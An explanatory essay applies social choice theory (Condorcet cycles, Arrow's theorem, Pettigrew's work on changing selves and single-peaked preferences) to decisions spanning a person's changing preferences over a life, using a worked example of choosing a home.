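# Majority cycles among a person's successive selves, and when gradual preference change rules them out

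## How the selves of one life can outvote each other in a cycle

People's preferences change over a life, and many of the choices that shape a life outlast the preferences behind them. One proposal for making such choices is to treat a person's successive selves as voters and compare the options two at a time by majority. A self, or time-slice, is the person during one stretch of life, with the preferences held then. The majorities can form a cycle, so that whichever option is chosen, most of the selves would prefer another. This can happen even if the person's preferences are consistent at every age.

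For example, a person might have to choose one of three homes: a city flat (C), a suburban house (S) or a village cottage (V). At 25 they rank them C, S, V, because they want to be near work and friends and find the village dull. By 45 they have children and rank the homes S, V, C, because they want a garden and the flat has too few rooms. At 65 they rank them V, C, S, because they now care most about quiet but prefer the city to the suburb for its hospitals.

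Suppose the person has to keep the same home for life, because a family trust will pay for only one purchase. If moving were free, the person could live in the flat at 25, the house at 45 and the cottage at 65, and every self would have its favourite. Selves come into conflict when a choice affects more than one period of life. With one vote for each self, the three comparisons come out as follows.

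| Comparison | Self at 25 (C, S, V) | Self at 45 (S, V, C) | Self at 65 (V, C, S) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C or S | C | S | C | C wins, 2 to 1 |
| S or V | S | S | V | S wins, 2 to 1 |
| V or C | C | V | V | V wins, 2 to 1 |

In social choice theory, the study of how groups turn many preferences into one decision, a *profile* is a list of rankings of the same options, here one for each self that votes. Option x beats option y if n(x, y), the number of selves that rank x above y, is larger than n(y, x). The results for all pairs together make up the *majority relation*. A *majority cycle*, or Condorcet cycle, occurs when x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option. In the example, n(C, S), n(S, V) and n(V, C) are all 2, so there is a cycle and no Condorcet winner.

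Although each of the three rankings is transitive (a self that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z), the majority relation is not. The cycle arises only when the selves' votes are counted, and no self has made a mistake in logic.

With three options and an odd number of equally weighted selves, none of them indifferent between any two options, a majority cycle exists exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. With more options, there can be both a cycle and a Condorcet winner. For example, if all three selves rank a house by the sea first, it beats every other option, while C, S and V still form a cycle below it. That cycle is harmless because nobody has to choose among C, S and V.

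When the selves' majority preferences form a cycle and no option beats all the others, a trustee or assistant acting for the person can't simply do what most of the selves want. The selves at 45 and 65 prefer the cottage to the flat, those at 25 and 45 prefer the house to the cottage, and those at 25 and 65 prefer the flat to the house. A trustee who followed the majority at every step would swap the flat for the cottage, the cottage for the house and the house for the flat, paying three sets of fees to end up at the first address. A knock-out vote would produce a winner, but whoever set the order of the votes would in effect choose it. If the flat is put against the house first, the cottage wins the final; if the house is put against the cottage first, the flat wins.

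The cycle would disappear if the person at 65 ranked the suburb second instead of the city (V, S, C). The house would then beat both the flat and the cottage by 2 to 1, making it the Condorcet winner, although two of the three selves would still rank something else first. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so three selves have 216 possible profiles, of which 12, or one in eighteen, contain a cycle. This fraction does not estimate how often real people have such cycles, because a person's rankings are not drawn at random.

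### From voters to selves

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, found the cycle in 1785 in an essay on the probability of majority decisions. His voters were separate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents the paradox with a group that splits into thirds, whose rankings have the same pattern as those of the person at 25, 45 and 65. (Its definition of a Condorcet winner is slightly more generous, since it also admits an option that only ties with some of the others. The difference matters only where ties can occur.)

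The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. He asked for a method that turns any profile into a single group ranking and meets three mild conditions. If everybody prefers x to y, the group ranking must put x above y. No individual's ranking may automatically become the group's. The group's order of x and y may depend only on how the individuals order those two. With three or more options, no method meets all of these requirements. Pairwise majority voting satisfies the three conditions but does not always produce a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* therefore concludes that Condorcet's paradox is not an isolated anomaly of one voting method.

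Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause (1986) applied Arrow's problem to a single person in their chapter *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker*. Faust complains of two souls in his breast. Like the group in Arrow's theorem, a person divided in this way has several rankings of the same options and needs one decision.

Five years later, Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, examined an assumption he found common among philosophers and social scientists, that individual choice raises fewer problems than collective choice. The assumption has a respectable basis. If a person's choices satisfy certain axioms of consistency, an observer can describe that person as maximising expected utility, on a scale that is fixed except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. The observer can then measure the person's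 values and explain the person's actions with a single schema. There is no equally neat way to measure a group's values and explain its actions.

Kavka argues against the contrast on the ground that a divided person also faces the problems of collective choice. The axioms describe someone whose preferences are already coherent, and they provide no method for reaching coherence from conflicting aims. In the running example, the person may satisfy every axiom at 25, at 45 and at 65, and an observer could construct a utility scale for each age, each with its own arbitrary zero and unit. These three scales would not provide a scale for the life as a whole, and their numbers could not simply be added, because the axioms don't fix how much a unit at 25 is worth at 65.

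*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018; published by Oxford University Press in December 2019) bases a theory of decision on dividing a person into successive selves. On the standard view, a rational choice depends on a person's beliefs and values, but if those values will change before the effects of the choice arrive, it is unclear which values should count. Pettigrew gives the example of his own decision about whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change how much he values an evening with friends. In another example, Fernando's pension scheme invites him to irrevocably commit a tenth of his future payments to charity. He favours this now but expects to prefer his children as beneficiaries once he retires.

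Pettigrew proposes treating such cases as problems of aggregation. The individuals are the person's past, present and possible future selves, the group is the person, and the task has the same form as combining the estimates of many climate scientists or the preferences of many citizens. In LSE's *Dementia decision making and changing selves*, he compares the present self to the head of a university department, a post that rotates among the members. The head may favour his or her own projects a little but has a duty to everyone else's. Pettigrew prefers combining the selves' degrees of belief and strengths of desire to holding a vote on their rankings.

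### Objections to the analogy

Pettigrew uses Arrow's condition against dictators to reject the view that a person's current self should decide alone. Nobody at 25 consults the person at 65, so one may ask why a count of ages should bind anyone. But if the current self always decided, a person could never weigh present values against how well a career will suit the values they will hold later. The view also creates a problem for a trustee choosing a home for life. The home serves three selves, each current in its turn, so the choice would depend on when the trust happened to pay out.

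Another objection is that the later selves are better informed. If the person at 65 knows more about what makes a home good, the selves are more like witnesses than voters, and it makes sense to learn from the best informed of them. Pettigrew examines a strong version of this idea, in which there is one true scale of value and each self's values are estimates of it. This would remove the problem, but he thinks it assumes too much, since there would have to be a fact about whether a life among books is better than a life amid nature, and by how much. The objection still applies to some parts of a ranking. If a 25-year-old puts the village last because of a false belief about the trains, a trustee should correct for that error before counting any votes.

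The make-up of the electorate is a harder matter, to my mind the point at which selves differ most from citizens.

Choosing a life can determine which selves there will be, whereas the voters in an election exist whatever the result. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri must choose between police training and a job as a conservation officer. The conservation job suits her present values, but she expects that police training would lead her to value conformity more, and that police work would then suit her. Choosing the police would therefore add a voter who favours the police. Pettigrew responds by using several possible sets of selves instead of one fixed set. The example of the three homes avoids this problem by assuming that the person will come to hold the rankings given for ages 45 and 65 whichever home the trust buys.

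These objections raise reasonable doubt about the authority of a majority count among one person's selves, but they don't affect the arithmetic. A cycle requires several rankings of the same options and a count, and the count comes out the same whether the rankings belong to different people or to one person at different times.

### Attributes as voters

A person's preferences can also form a majority cycle at a single moment, if they judge options by several attributes and give each attribute a vote. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, describes an engineer who compares four designs, a, b, c and d, in order of increasing power. By weight the ranking is a, b, c, d. By the ratio of power to weight it is c, b, d, a, and by cost it is d, a, b, c. Design a ranks above b on two of the three criteria, b ranks above d on two, and d ranks above a on two.

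Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, find the same pattern in choices under risk. One gamble is stochastically greater than another if it is more likely than not to pay the larger amount. This relation need not be transitive. Suppose gamble X pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, gamble Y pays 1, 6 or 8, and gamble Z pays 3, 5 or 7. All three pay 5 on average. Of the nine equally likely pairs of outcomes, X pays more than Y in five, Y more than Z in five, and Z more than X in five. A person who always takes the gamble that will probably pay more therefore chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Butler and Blavatskyy argue that such choices can be justified.

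That conclusion concerns the preferences of one self at one time. It does not apply to the person with three homes, whose preferences are not circular at any age. But if conflicts between the attributes of the flat, the house and the cottage gave the 45-year-old circular preferences, that self would have no ranking to contribute, and there could be no vote among the ages. The vote therefore requires each self to have settled its own conflicts between attributes. Whether people manage this is partly an empirical question. Kenneth May's 1954 experiment, described later with the evidence on preference change, was an early attempt to test it.

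Citizens have equal votes, but attributes such as cost, weight and safety would rarely matter equally in a design, as the philosopher Maarten Franssen pointed out in work that Gaertner discusses. Gaertner thinks this difference is manageable, since one can count an important criterion more than once or add a second criterion closely related to it. Selves raise a similar problem, because a stretch of life may be long or short. Unlike attributes, though, selves are ordered in time, so one can ask by what steps a person's ranking at 25 turned into their ranking at 45.

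This order gives reason to hope that many lives are free of cycles. Arrow's theorem allows for every possible profile, but a life may not be able to produce them all. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) describes changes of value as gradual or abrupt, long-lasting or short-lived, and these differences could matter a good deal to the vote. In the example, the self at 25 prefers the flat to the house, the self at 45 prefers the house, and the self at 65 prefers the flat again. The preference for the flat is a returning preference, one that a person gives up and later holds again, whereas the order of each of the other two pairs changes only once. A limit on which rankings may occur together in a profile is a domain restriction, and the rest of this report asks which kinds of change over time impose a restriction strong enough to make a majority cycle impossible. Having plausible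 reasons at each age is not enough to rule out a cycle. Each of Gaertner's three criteria ranks the designs in a way that any engineer would recognise, and it is just as ordinary to want friends nearby at 25, a garden at 45 and a hospital within reach at 65.

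## Choosing which selves vote and how much each counts

In the example of the three homes, the person at 25, at 45 and at 65 had one vote each. The facts of the person's life don't determine that arrangement, so a trustee has to decide where one self ends and the next begins, whether past selves still vote, how to treat selves that may never exist, and how many votes each self gets. These decisions can change which home wins and can create or remove a cycle.

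### Where to cut a life

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, held that personal identity consists only in psychological and physical continuity. These connections come in degrees. A woman of 60 may share few aims with herself at 20 and nearly all of them with herself at 59. If Parfit is right, there is no date on which one self gives way to another, and a trustee may divide a life wherever it serves the purpose. For a vote on homes, it is useful to divide the life where the person's ranking of the homes changes. An *outlook* is an unbroken stretch of life with one ranking.

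The simplest rule gives each outlook one vote, however long it lasts. This keeps a short old age from counting for little, which matters if a badly chosen home does the most harm then. But it also lets six months of enthusiasm for the countryside at 19 count as much as four decades of family life.

The rule's result also depends on how one counts outlooks, even when the person's preferences stay the same. Suppose the person ranks the house first, the cottage second and the flat third both before and after the children leave, at first because of the bedrooms and later because of the garden. A trustee who sees two selves there has four voters. The house still beats the cottage and the cottage still beats the flat, each by 3 to 1, but the flat and the house draw 2 to 2, so the cycle is gone. If the trustee sees three selves in the same period, the house also beats the flat, by 3 to 2, and becomes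 the Condorcet winner.

Giving each year one vote removes this difficulty, because splitting a period in two divides its votes without changing the total. Suppose someone holds the same three rankings in the same order, but for 20, 40 and 15 years.

| Comparison | C, S, V (20 years) | S, V, C (40 years) | V, C, S (15 years) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C or S | C | S | C | S wins, 40 to 35 |
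| S or V | S | S | V | S wins, 60 to 15 |
| V or C | C | V | V | V wins, 55 to 20 |

The majority relation now ranks the options S, V, C, so the house is the Condorcet winner. If each outlook gets one vote instead, the same life produces a cycle.

The result matches the ranking the person holds for 40 years because 40 is more than half of 75. In this profile, every comparison sets one outlook against the other two, so there is a cycle exactly when each outlook has fewer than half the votes. If the 40-year outlook lasted only 34 years, the flat would beat the house by 35 to 34 and the cycle would return. A trustee who counts years therefore needs a fairly good forecast of how long each outlook will last.

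A self with more than half of the votes is also a dictator in Arrow's sense, since its ranking prevails whatever the others want. One can defend this for the choice of a home, which a person uses year by year, and there I think weighting selves by years is the better default. It suits other choices badly. An advance directive about care in a last illness applies only during the last few months of life, and the decades before then are a poor measure of what is at stake.

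*Instants* are the finest cut. *The non-democratic side of regular sets* (2020) considers a person who must choose between two candidates by a deadline and treats every instant before it as a voter. The choice is clear if the person favours the same candidate throughout, but a person who keeps wavering may favour each candidate at infinitely many instants, so counting instants can't separate them. The total time spent favouring each candidate can still differ, which is another reason to count by duration when the cut is fine.

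### Past selves and ties

If the trust pays out when the person is 45, does the 25-year-old self still vote? In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) describes a most prudent life as one in which the person always acted to best coordinate and satisfy past, present and future desires. By that standard, a past self's desires count. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) supports the opposite view. It compares moments in time to generations and calls it intuitive that the living should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences. Another reason against giving the 25-year-old self a vote is that it will never live in the home the trust buys at 45.

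That last point may not settle the matter. *Prudence and past selves* (2018) argues that past selves can benefit in at least two ways, and that traditional accounts of prudence can't easily accommodate such benefits.

In an example of Pettigrew's, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, then dropped the ambition entirely and took up physics. She then receives two offers on the same day, one to join a band and one to study physics. It is hard to believe that her earlier selves should outvote her current one merely because there were more of them. Pettigrew thinks past selves' values deserve some weight if the person now justly benefits from sacrifices those selves made. If the person at 25 went without holidays to add to the trust's fund, the trustee would have a reason to consider what that self was saving for.

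In the running example, dropping the 25-year-old leaves two voters, with the rankings S, V, C and V, C, S. Both prefer the cottage to the flat, and the house ties with each of them. This removes the cycle but still leaves no Condorcet winner.

Ties of this kind can arise whenever the number of equal votes is even. With an odd number, a tie requires at least one self to be indifferent between the two options, and with unequal weights, the total weight on each side must match. A tie is less troublesome than a cycle, but it can still prevent the results from forming a ranking. Here the flat ties with the house and the house ties with the cottage, yet the flat loses to the cottage by 2 to 0. A trustee can still rule out the flat and choose between the house and the cottage by a rule fixed in advance. One such rule is to count the remaining years, which selects the cottage if the person will want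 the house most for another 15 years and the cottage most for the 20 after that.

### Selves that may never exist

The example has so far assumed that the 65-year-old will certainly rank the homes V, C, S. Suppose instead that this happens with probability p, and that otherwise the person keeps the ranking S, V, C. A natural rule multiplies each possible self's vote by that self's probability. The flat then gets 1 + p votes against the house's 2 − p, so the flat wins only if p is above one half. The house beats the cottage and the cottage beats the flat whatever p is. The three results therefore form a cycle if p is above one half, and the house is the Condorcet winner if p is below it.

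At p = 0.4 the house beats the flat by 1.6 votes to 1.4, but there is a 40 per cent chance that the majority preferences of the three selves who actually live this life will form a cycle. Probability weighting gives the trustee a reasonable bet, but it doesn't guarantee that most of the actual selves will prefer the house to each alternative.

Possible selves are harder to handle when the choice determines which of them will exist. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they don't. If both possible selves vote, the result is a tie. If only the self that the choice brings about may vote, it votes against whatever the person chose.

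Bykvist responds in *Prudence for Changing Selves* that prudence should disregard how a person would feel about a life if they weren't leading it. On this view, the unmarried self's longing for marriage doesn't count in favour of marrying. The principle is plausible, but it doesn't fit a pairwise vote, in which each self compares two lives but leads only one of them. Applying it would require comparing how the married self feels about marriage with how the unmarried self feels about being single, and we can't make that comparison from their two separate rankings.

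Possible selves can also be treated as voters even if their values stay the same. In *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, Briggs (2010) interprets rival rules for choosing under uncertainty as voting rules, with the agent's possible future selves as the electorate. The known counterexamples to these rules then have the structure of voting paradoxes. Briggs argues that in most decisions the possible selves agree, and that all plausible rules then lead to the same choice.

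### What each self has to rank

Votes can be added up only if they concern the same options. The 25-year-old wants to live in the flat at 25 and the 65-year-old wants to live in the cottage at 65, so these preferences don't conflict. The trust needs to ask each self which home the person should keep for life. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* points out that when theorists treat each time step as a separate decision maker, each one expresses preferences about what happens at all times, not just at its own.

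The selves must also share the same description of each option. If the 25-year-old pictures a village with a fast train and the 65-year-old pictures one with no through traffic, they are ranking two different cottages. A description that leaves out such details can produce a false consensus.

Pettigrew illustrates this with two people, Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home. Staying at home has a utility of 0 for both. Maura would value a film about the president at 3 and a political drama at −5, and she is 75 per cent sure that it is about the president. Noni's values are reversed, and she is 75 per cent sure that it is a drama. Each expects a utility of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going, so both vote to go. But whichever kind of film it is, one of them will gain 3 and the other will lose 5, an average of −1.

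Selves can likewise agree on the cottage because each has a different mistaken picture of the village. Pettigrew recommends describing the outcomes in enough detail that adding more would not change how any past, present or possible future self values them. For the homes, that means stating the journey to work, the number of rooms, the garden, the noise and the distance to a hospital, although no single self cares about all of these. He also uses the person's present beliefs throughout and combines only the selves' values. A trustee can do something similar by asking how each self would rank the homes given the best current information about them.

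### Rankings or strengths of preference

Even once the electorate and the options are settled, Pettigrew doubts that anyone should count rankings. He begins with Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how the individuals rank those two. The *Borda count* violates it. With n options, each self gives n points to its favourite, n − 1 to the next and so on down to 1, and the option with the highest average score wins.

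Pettigrew imagines two people, each choosing among five careers. Both have a present self who prefers police work to being a librarian, and two equally likely future selves who prefer being a librarian. The two people's selves rank the other careers, ranger, carpenter and actor, in different places. For each possible future, he averages the points a career gets from the present self and the future self, then takes the expected value over the two futures. For one person, librarian scores 4.5 and police officer 4.25. For the other, police officer scores 3.5 and librarian 2.25, chiefly because their present self ranks police officer first and librarian last. Arrow's condition requires the two careers to come in the same order for both people. Pettigrew thinks the condition is at fault, because how many careers a self ranks between two others is a rough sign of how strongly it prefers one to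 the other.

A common complaint about the Borda count is that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. Pettigrew replies that the count for one person uses the selves' true rankings, not their reports. A present self could try to cultivate a dislike of books to lower the librarian's score, but Pettigrew doubts this is easy. The Borda count doesn't separate the three homes if each outlook has one vote, because every home comes first once, second once and last once, so all three average 2 points.

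His more basic argument is that even a full ranking says little about strength. Someone may care enormously about joining the police and hardly distinguish between the other four careers, while someone else with the same ranking finds all five almost equally good. He gives two groups of three voters, with these utilities for options a and b:

| Group and option | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Average |
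|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, a | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| First group, b | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second group, a | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Second group, b | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

In both groups, voters 1 and 3 prefer a and voter 2 prefers b. Any method that uses only rankings must give the same result for both groups, and a majority vote selects a. The average is higher for a in the first group and for b in the second, where voter 2 has far more to lose. Pettigrew concludes that if we know the strengths of the preferences, we should combine them. He does this with a weighted average of utilities, which also avoids cycles.

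The averages mean something only if one unit of utility is worth the same to every voter. Each voter's unit is arbitrary, so voter 2's numbers would describe that voter equally well if they were all divided by ten. In the second group, this changes voter 2's utilities to 0.1 and 1. The averages become 3.7 for a and 3 for b, which changes the winner. The rankings, and therefore the majority vote, stay the same.

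Pettigrew accepts that he needs a common scale and considers several ways to get one. He rejects the rule of setting each self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, because under it a man who keeps imagining worse tortures would raise the value of his lemon ice cream. He proposes comparing differences in value instead. At 45, a person might judge that the flat's appeal has fallen since 25 by as much as the gap in appeal between the flat and the house at 25. Two such judgements, about outcomes that the person does not value equally, are enough to fix the zero and unit of the later scale in terms of the earlier one.

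People may well be able to make such judgements when they look back, but looking ahead is harder, because the person who chooses at 25 has to make them for two selves they have not yet been. Many people can foresee that they will want a garden once they have children, but not how much. This is the strongest argument for rankings, which need no common scale. The drawback is that a majority vote gives a slight inclination the same weight as a desperate need. A trustee should use reliable information about the strength of preferences when it is available, but counting votes is better than inventing numbers.

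### How far the weights can guide a choice

Averaging strengths does not remove the need to decide how much each self counts. Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the strictly rational part of his theory requires only that the weights add up to one. Whether Fernando should commit part of his pension to charity therefore depends entirely on the weights he picks. (In the published book, his retired self would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets.)

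Pettigrew's main reason for giving a self more weight is that it is psychologically closer to the present one, for example because they share more memories and values. This supports Fernando's present wish to give. Burri responds with the case of Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, Fernanda should bind herself to the portraits, although it seems at least as reasonable to give more weight to the morally better values of her later self. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate that consideration too, but Burri objects that it can accommodate so many. She still recommends the book because she believes no work in decision theory can do much better.

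Weighting selves by their closeness to the present one also gives a trustee different answers as the person ages. Suppose the person at 25 gives 60 per cent of the weight to the present self, 25 per cent to the self at 45 and 15 per cent to the self at 65. The flat wins. If the person at 65 reverses these weights, the cottage wins. With a more even division of 45, 35 and 20 per cent, no self has half of the votes and the cycle returns. Reasonable people can disagree about these weights, so it would be useful to know when a life is free of cycles under every weighting.

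### The objection from practical unity

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss how an AI system should help someone whose preferences change. They object to views like Pettigrew's that treat a person as a group of selves. They grant that one might combine the preferences of a person's time-slices, but see two difficulties: how to weight past, present and future slices, and the practical unity that makes someone a person and not a collection of conscious moments.

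The idea of practical unity comes from Christine Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989). Korsgaard first argues that someone is one person at a single moment because they have to act and have only one body to act with. If the two halves of a brain sent opposite signals to the limbs, neither half would achieve anything until their signals matched. Her second reason is that people deliberate as if something over and above their desires chooses which to act on.

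She then extends the argument over time. Careers, friendships and families take years, and in pursuing them a person already acts as someone who will be there later. Asking why the present self should cooperate with future ones assumes that the present self has reasons independent of theirs. From the standpoint of action, she writes, "no clear content can be given to the idea of a merely present self".

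This is a good objection to a trustee who assumes the 25-year-old cares only about the next few years. Someone who plans at 25 to raise a family already has a reason to care how many bedrooms they will have at 45, and their ranking of homes for life should reflect that. When a choice falls within one continuing plan, the selves may have no disagreement to settle by vote.

But a plan can also lapse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preference changes caused by learning from what they call genuine value change, in which the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. If the person's priorities change in this second way between 25 and 65, the unity of their agency doesn't tell a trustee which home to buy. Korsgaard compares a person to a state, which exists only where citizens have adopted a way of resolving conflicts and making decisions together. A vote among selves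 could be such a procedure, but on her account it would have authority only because the person had adopted it. A trustee who wants to use one therefore has good reason to ask the person first.

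## When a person's ideal moves along one scale

A person might judge homes by their distance from the city centre all their life, but want to live close in at one age and further out at another. If every self judges the options on one shared scale in this way, majority votes among the selves can't form a cycle, even if the ideal distance rises and falls over the years.

The economist Duncan Black proved the main result for committees in 1948. His theory suits votes on a quantity such as the legal school-leaving age, an example from Vlek's account of the paper in *Duncan Black* (2009). A member whose first choice is 16 will normally prefer 17 to 18 and 15 to 14. *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948* reproduces a passage in which the committee may meet in one room or be scattered over part of a country. The proof also holds for a person's selves, who are scattered over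 time.

### Single-peaked preferences

When options are arranged in a fixed order on a line, a self's ranking is *single-peaked* on that line if the self likes options less and less as one moves away from its favourite in either direction. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, show that this holds exactly when the self never ranks an option y below both x and z, where y lies between them. If it did, its favourite would lie on one side of y, and it would prefer an option on the other side to y. It is enough to check each set of three neighbouring options. A profile is single-peaked if every self's ranking is single-peaked on the same line, though their favourites may differ.

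Only the options at the two ends of the line can come last, so if three different options each come last for some self, no line fits. The same test applies within any set of three options.

The profile from the first section fails this test. The person ranks the cottage (V) last at 25, the flat (C) last at 45 and the suburban house (S) last at 65. Apart from reversals, three homes can be arranged on a line in three ways, one for each choice of the middle home. Whichever home is in the middle, the person ranks it last at one of the three ages, which breaks the rule.

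Failing the test doesn't prove there is a cycle. If the 45-year-old ranked the homes V, S, C instead, each home would still come last once, but the cottage would beat both of the others by 2 to 1. Of the possible profiles of three selves and three homes, 48 fail the test, but only 12 contain a cycle.

### Why the median favourite wins

Suppose the number of selves, n, is odd and no self is indifferent between any two options. If the selves are ordered by where their favourites lie on the line, from left to right, the self in position (n + 1)/2 is the median self by ideal point, and w is its favourite.

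If x is any option to the left of w, the median self prefers w to x. So does every self after it in the order, because w either is that self's favourite or lies between x and its favourite. Together they make up (n + 1)/2 selves, more than half. The same argument with left and right exchanged covers the options to the right of w. So w beats every other option and is the Condorcet winner.

This doesn't yet exclude a cycle among lower-ranked options, like the one among C, S and V when every self ranks a house by the sea first. Elkind and colleagues give a short proof that single-peaked preferences exclude these cycles too. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. One of the three lies between the other two on the line, and since a cycle has no starting point, we can call that one y. More than half of the selves prefer x to y and more than half prefer z to x, so at least one self ranks z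 above x and x above y. That self puts the middle option below both of the others, which contradicts single-peakedness. With an odd number of selves there are also no ties, so the majority relation is a complete ranking.

Puppe and Slinko (2018), in *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property*, credit this discovery to Black and Arrow. Black also saw that when preferences are not single-peaked, there may be no motion that can defeat all the others. He thought this "by no means exceptional", as Vlek quotes him.

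The proof of transitivity also works if the selves have unequal weights, because two groups that each hold more than half of the total weight must share a member. So when the profile is single-peaked, a trustee can give one vote to each outlook or one to each year without creating a cycle, although the choice can affect which home wins.

### An ideal that moves back and forth

Suppose the flat is in the city centre, the house is 5 kilometres out and the cottage is 10 kilometres out. The trustee considers five selves, each of which prefers whichever of two homes is closer to its ideal distance from the centre.

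| Age | Ideal (km) | Distance from ideal to C, S, V | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 1, 4, 9 | C, S, V |
| 35 | 3 | 3, 2, 7 | S, C, V |
| 45 | 6 | 6, 1, 4 | S, V, C |
| 55 | 4 | 4, 1, 6 | S, C, V |
| 65 | 8 | 8, 3, 2 | V, S, C |

The house beats both the flat and the cottage by 4 to 1, and the flat beats the cottage by 3 to 2, so the majority ranking is house, flat, cottage. The person prefers the flat to the cottage at 25 and 35, the cottage at 45, the flat again at 55 and the cottage again at 65. A person can therefore return to an earlier preference without creating a majority cycle.

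The majority ranking is the same as the ranking at 55, because the 55-year-old's ideal of 4 is the middle one of the five (1, 3, 4, 6 and 8). A self prefers the flat to the house if its ideal is below 2.5, the flat to the cottage if its ideal is below 5, and the house to the cottage if its ideal is below 7.5. The selves with ideals of 6 and 8 therefore agree with the 55-year-old that the house is better than the flat, and the selves with ideals of 1 and 3 agree that both the flat and the house are better than the cottage. The 45-year-old, who is in the middle of the life, prefers the cottage to the flat and loses that vote.

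The votes don't depend on the age at which the person held each ideal. If the ideal had moved steadily outwards from 1 to 3, 4, 6 and 8, every vote would have come out the same. The change doesn't have to be gradual to rule out a cycle either, since a jump from 1 to 8 in one year also leaves the ideal on the scale.

The trustee doesn't need exact forecasts. Any median ideal between 2.5 and 5 gives the ranking S, C, V, and the house wins as long as the median is between 2.5 and 7.5. The result also doesn't depend on how extreme the outermost selves are. If the ideal at 65 were 20 kilometres instead of 8, the average of the five ideals would rise from 4.4 to 6.8, but the median would still be 4.

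For a similar reason, members of a committee that adopts the median favourite can't gain by misreporting their own favourites. A member to the left of the median who reports a favourite further left changes nothing, and one who reports a favourite to the right of the median can only move the result further away. This protects a trustee less than it protects a committee, because the 25-year-old may be the only source of information about all five selves.

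### An even number of selves

With an even number of selves, ties are possible, but the strict majority relation is still transitive. Suppose x beats y and y beats z, but x does not beat z. Then at least half of the selves prefer z to x. A group of at least half shares a member with any group of more than half, so some self ranks the middle option last, whichever of the three it is. This is the same contradiction as in the earlier proof.

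Ties need not be transitive, even when rankings are single-peaked. The earlier example of the 45-year-old and the 65-year-old voting without the 25-year-old shows this, since their rankings are single-peaked with the cottage in the middle. In Black's committee, the chair had to settle a tie between the two middle favourites.

An option loses no vote if it is one of the two middle favourites or lies between them. Suppose five homes stand in a row and six selves' favourites are the first, first, second, fourth, fourth and fifth. The two middle favourites are the second and fourth homes, so the second, third and fourth are all unbeaten, although the third is nobody's favourite.

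### Selves that judge distance differently

The five selves in the example all measure distance the same way, but single-peakedness doesn't require this. One self may mind noise more than isolation, and so dislike a home slightly too close to the centre more than one much too far out.

When selves differ like this, the majority ranking may not belong to any of them. *Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences* (2015) mentions this possibility in a footnote, and Elkind and colleagues illustrate it with three voters and four options. For the homes, add a remote farmhouse (F) beyond the village, and suppose that the person has these rankings:

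| Age | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | C, S, V, F |
| 45 | S, V, F, C |
| 65 | V, S, C, F |

All three rankings are single-peaked on the line flat, house, cottage, farmhouse. The majority ranking is house, cottage, flat, farmhouse, with each home beating the next by 2 to 1. No self holds this ranking. The 45-year-old has the median favourite but prefers the farmhouse to the flat, and the other two selves outvote it.

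These rankings can't come from a common measure of distance, wherever the four homes stand. The 45-year-old prefers the farmhouse to the flat, so their ideal would have to lie beyond the midpoint between the two. The 65-year-old prefers the flat, so their ideal would have to lie short of it. The 45-year-old's ideal would then be further out than the 65-year-old's. But the 45-year-old prefers the house to the cottage and the 65-year-old prefers the cottage to the house, so the 45-year-old's ideal would also have to be closer in.

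A trustee who wants a second choice in case someone else buys the house therefore shouldn't copy the median self's ranking. The safe method is to remove the winner and find the median favourite among the remaining homes. Without the house, the three favourites are C, V and V, so the cottage (V) comes second. Without the cottage as well, they are C, F and C, so the flat (C) comes third.

The resulting ranking is always single-peaked on the same line. Of two options on the same side of the winner, the one nearer the winner ranks higher, because more than half of the selves have their favourites at the winner or on its other side, and all of those selves prefer the nearer option.

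### Selves that don't share a scale

The proofs fail if one self no longer sees the options as points on the common line. In the original cycle, the rankings at 25 (C, S, V) and 45 (S, V, C) are both single-peaked with the suburban house in the middle. At 65, the person wants either the quiet of the village or the hospitals of the city, and likes the suburb least because it offers neither. That self's liking falls and then rises along the line from flat to cottage.

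Preferences with this shape, which economists call single-caved, don't produce majority cycles if every self has them. Reversing all the rankings makes them single-peaked, and that reversal can't create or remove a cycle. Cycles can arise when some selves have single-peaked preferences and others have single-caved ones.

Elkind and colleagues describe such a mixture as single-peaked on a circle. The two ends of the line are joined to form a circle, and each self's ranking has a single peak on the line made by cutting that circle at some point. For the 65-year-old, cutting between the flat and the house gives the line S, V, C, on which the ranking V, C, S has a single peak. Because different selves can cut the circle in different places, the condition doesn't rule out any pattern of majority wins and losses, as the survey reports Dominik Peters and Martin Lackner proved.

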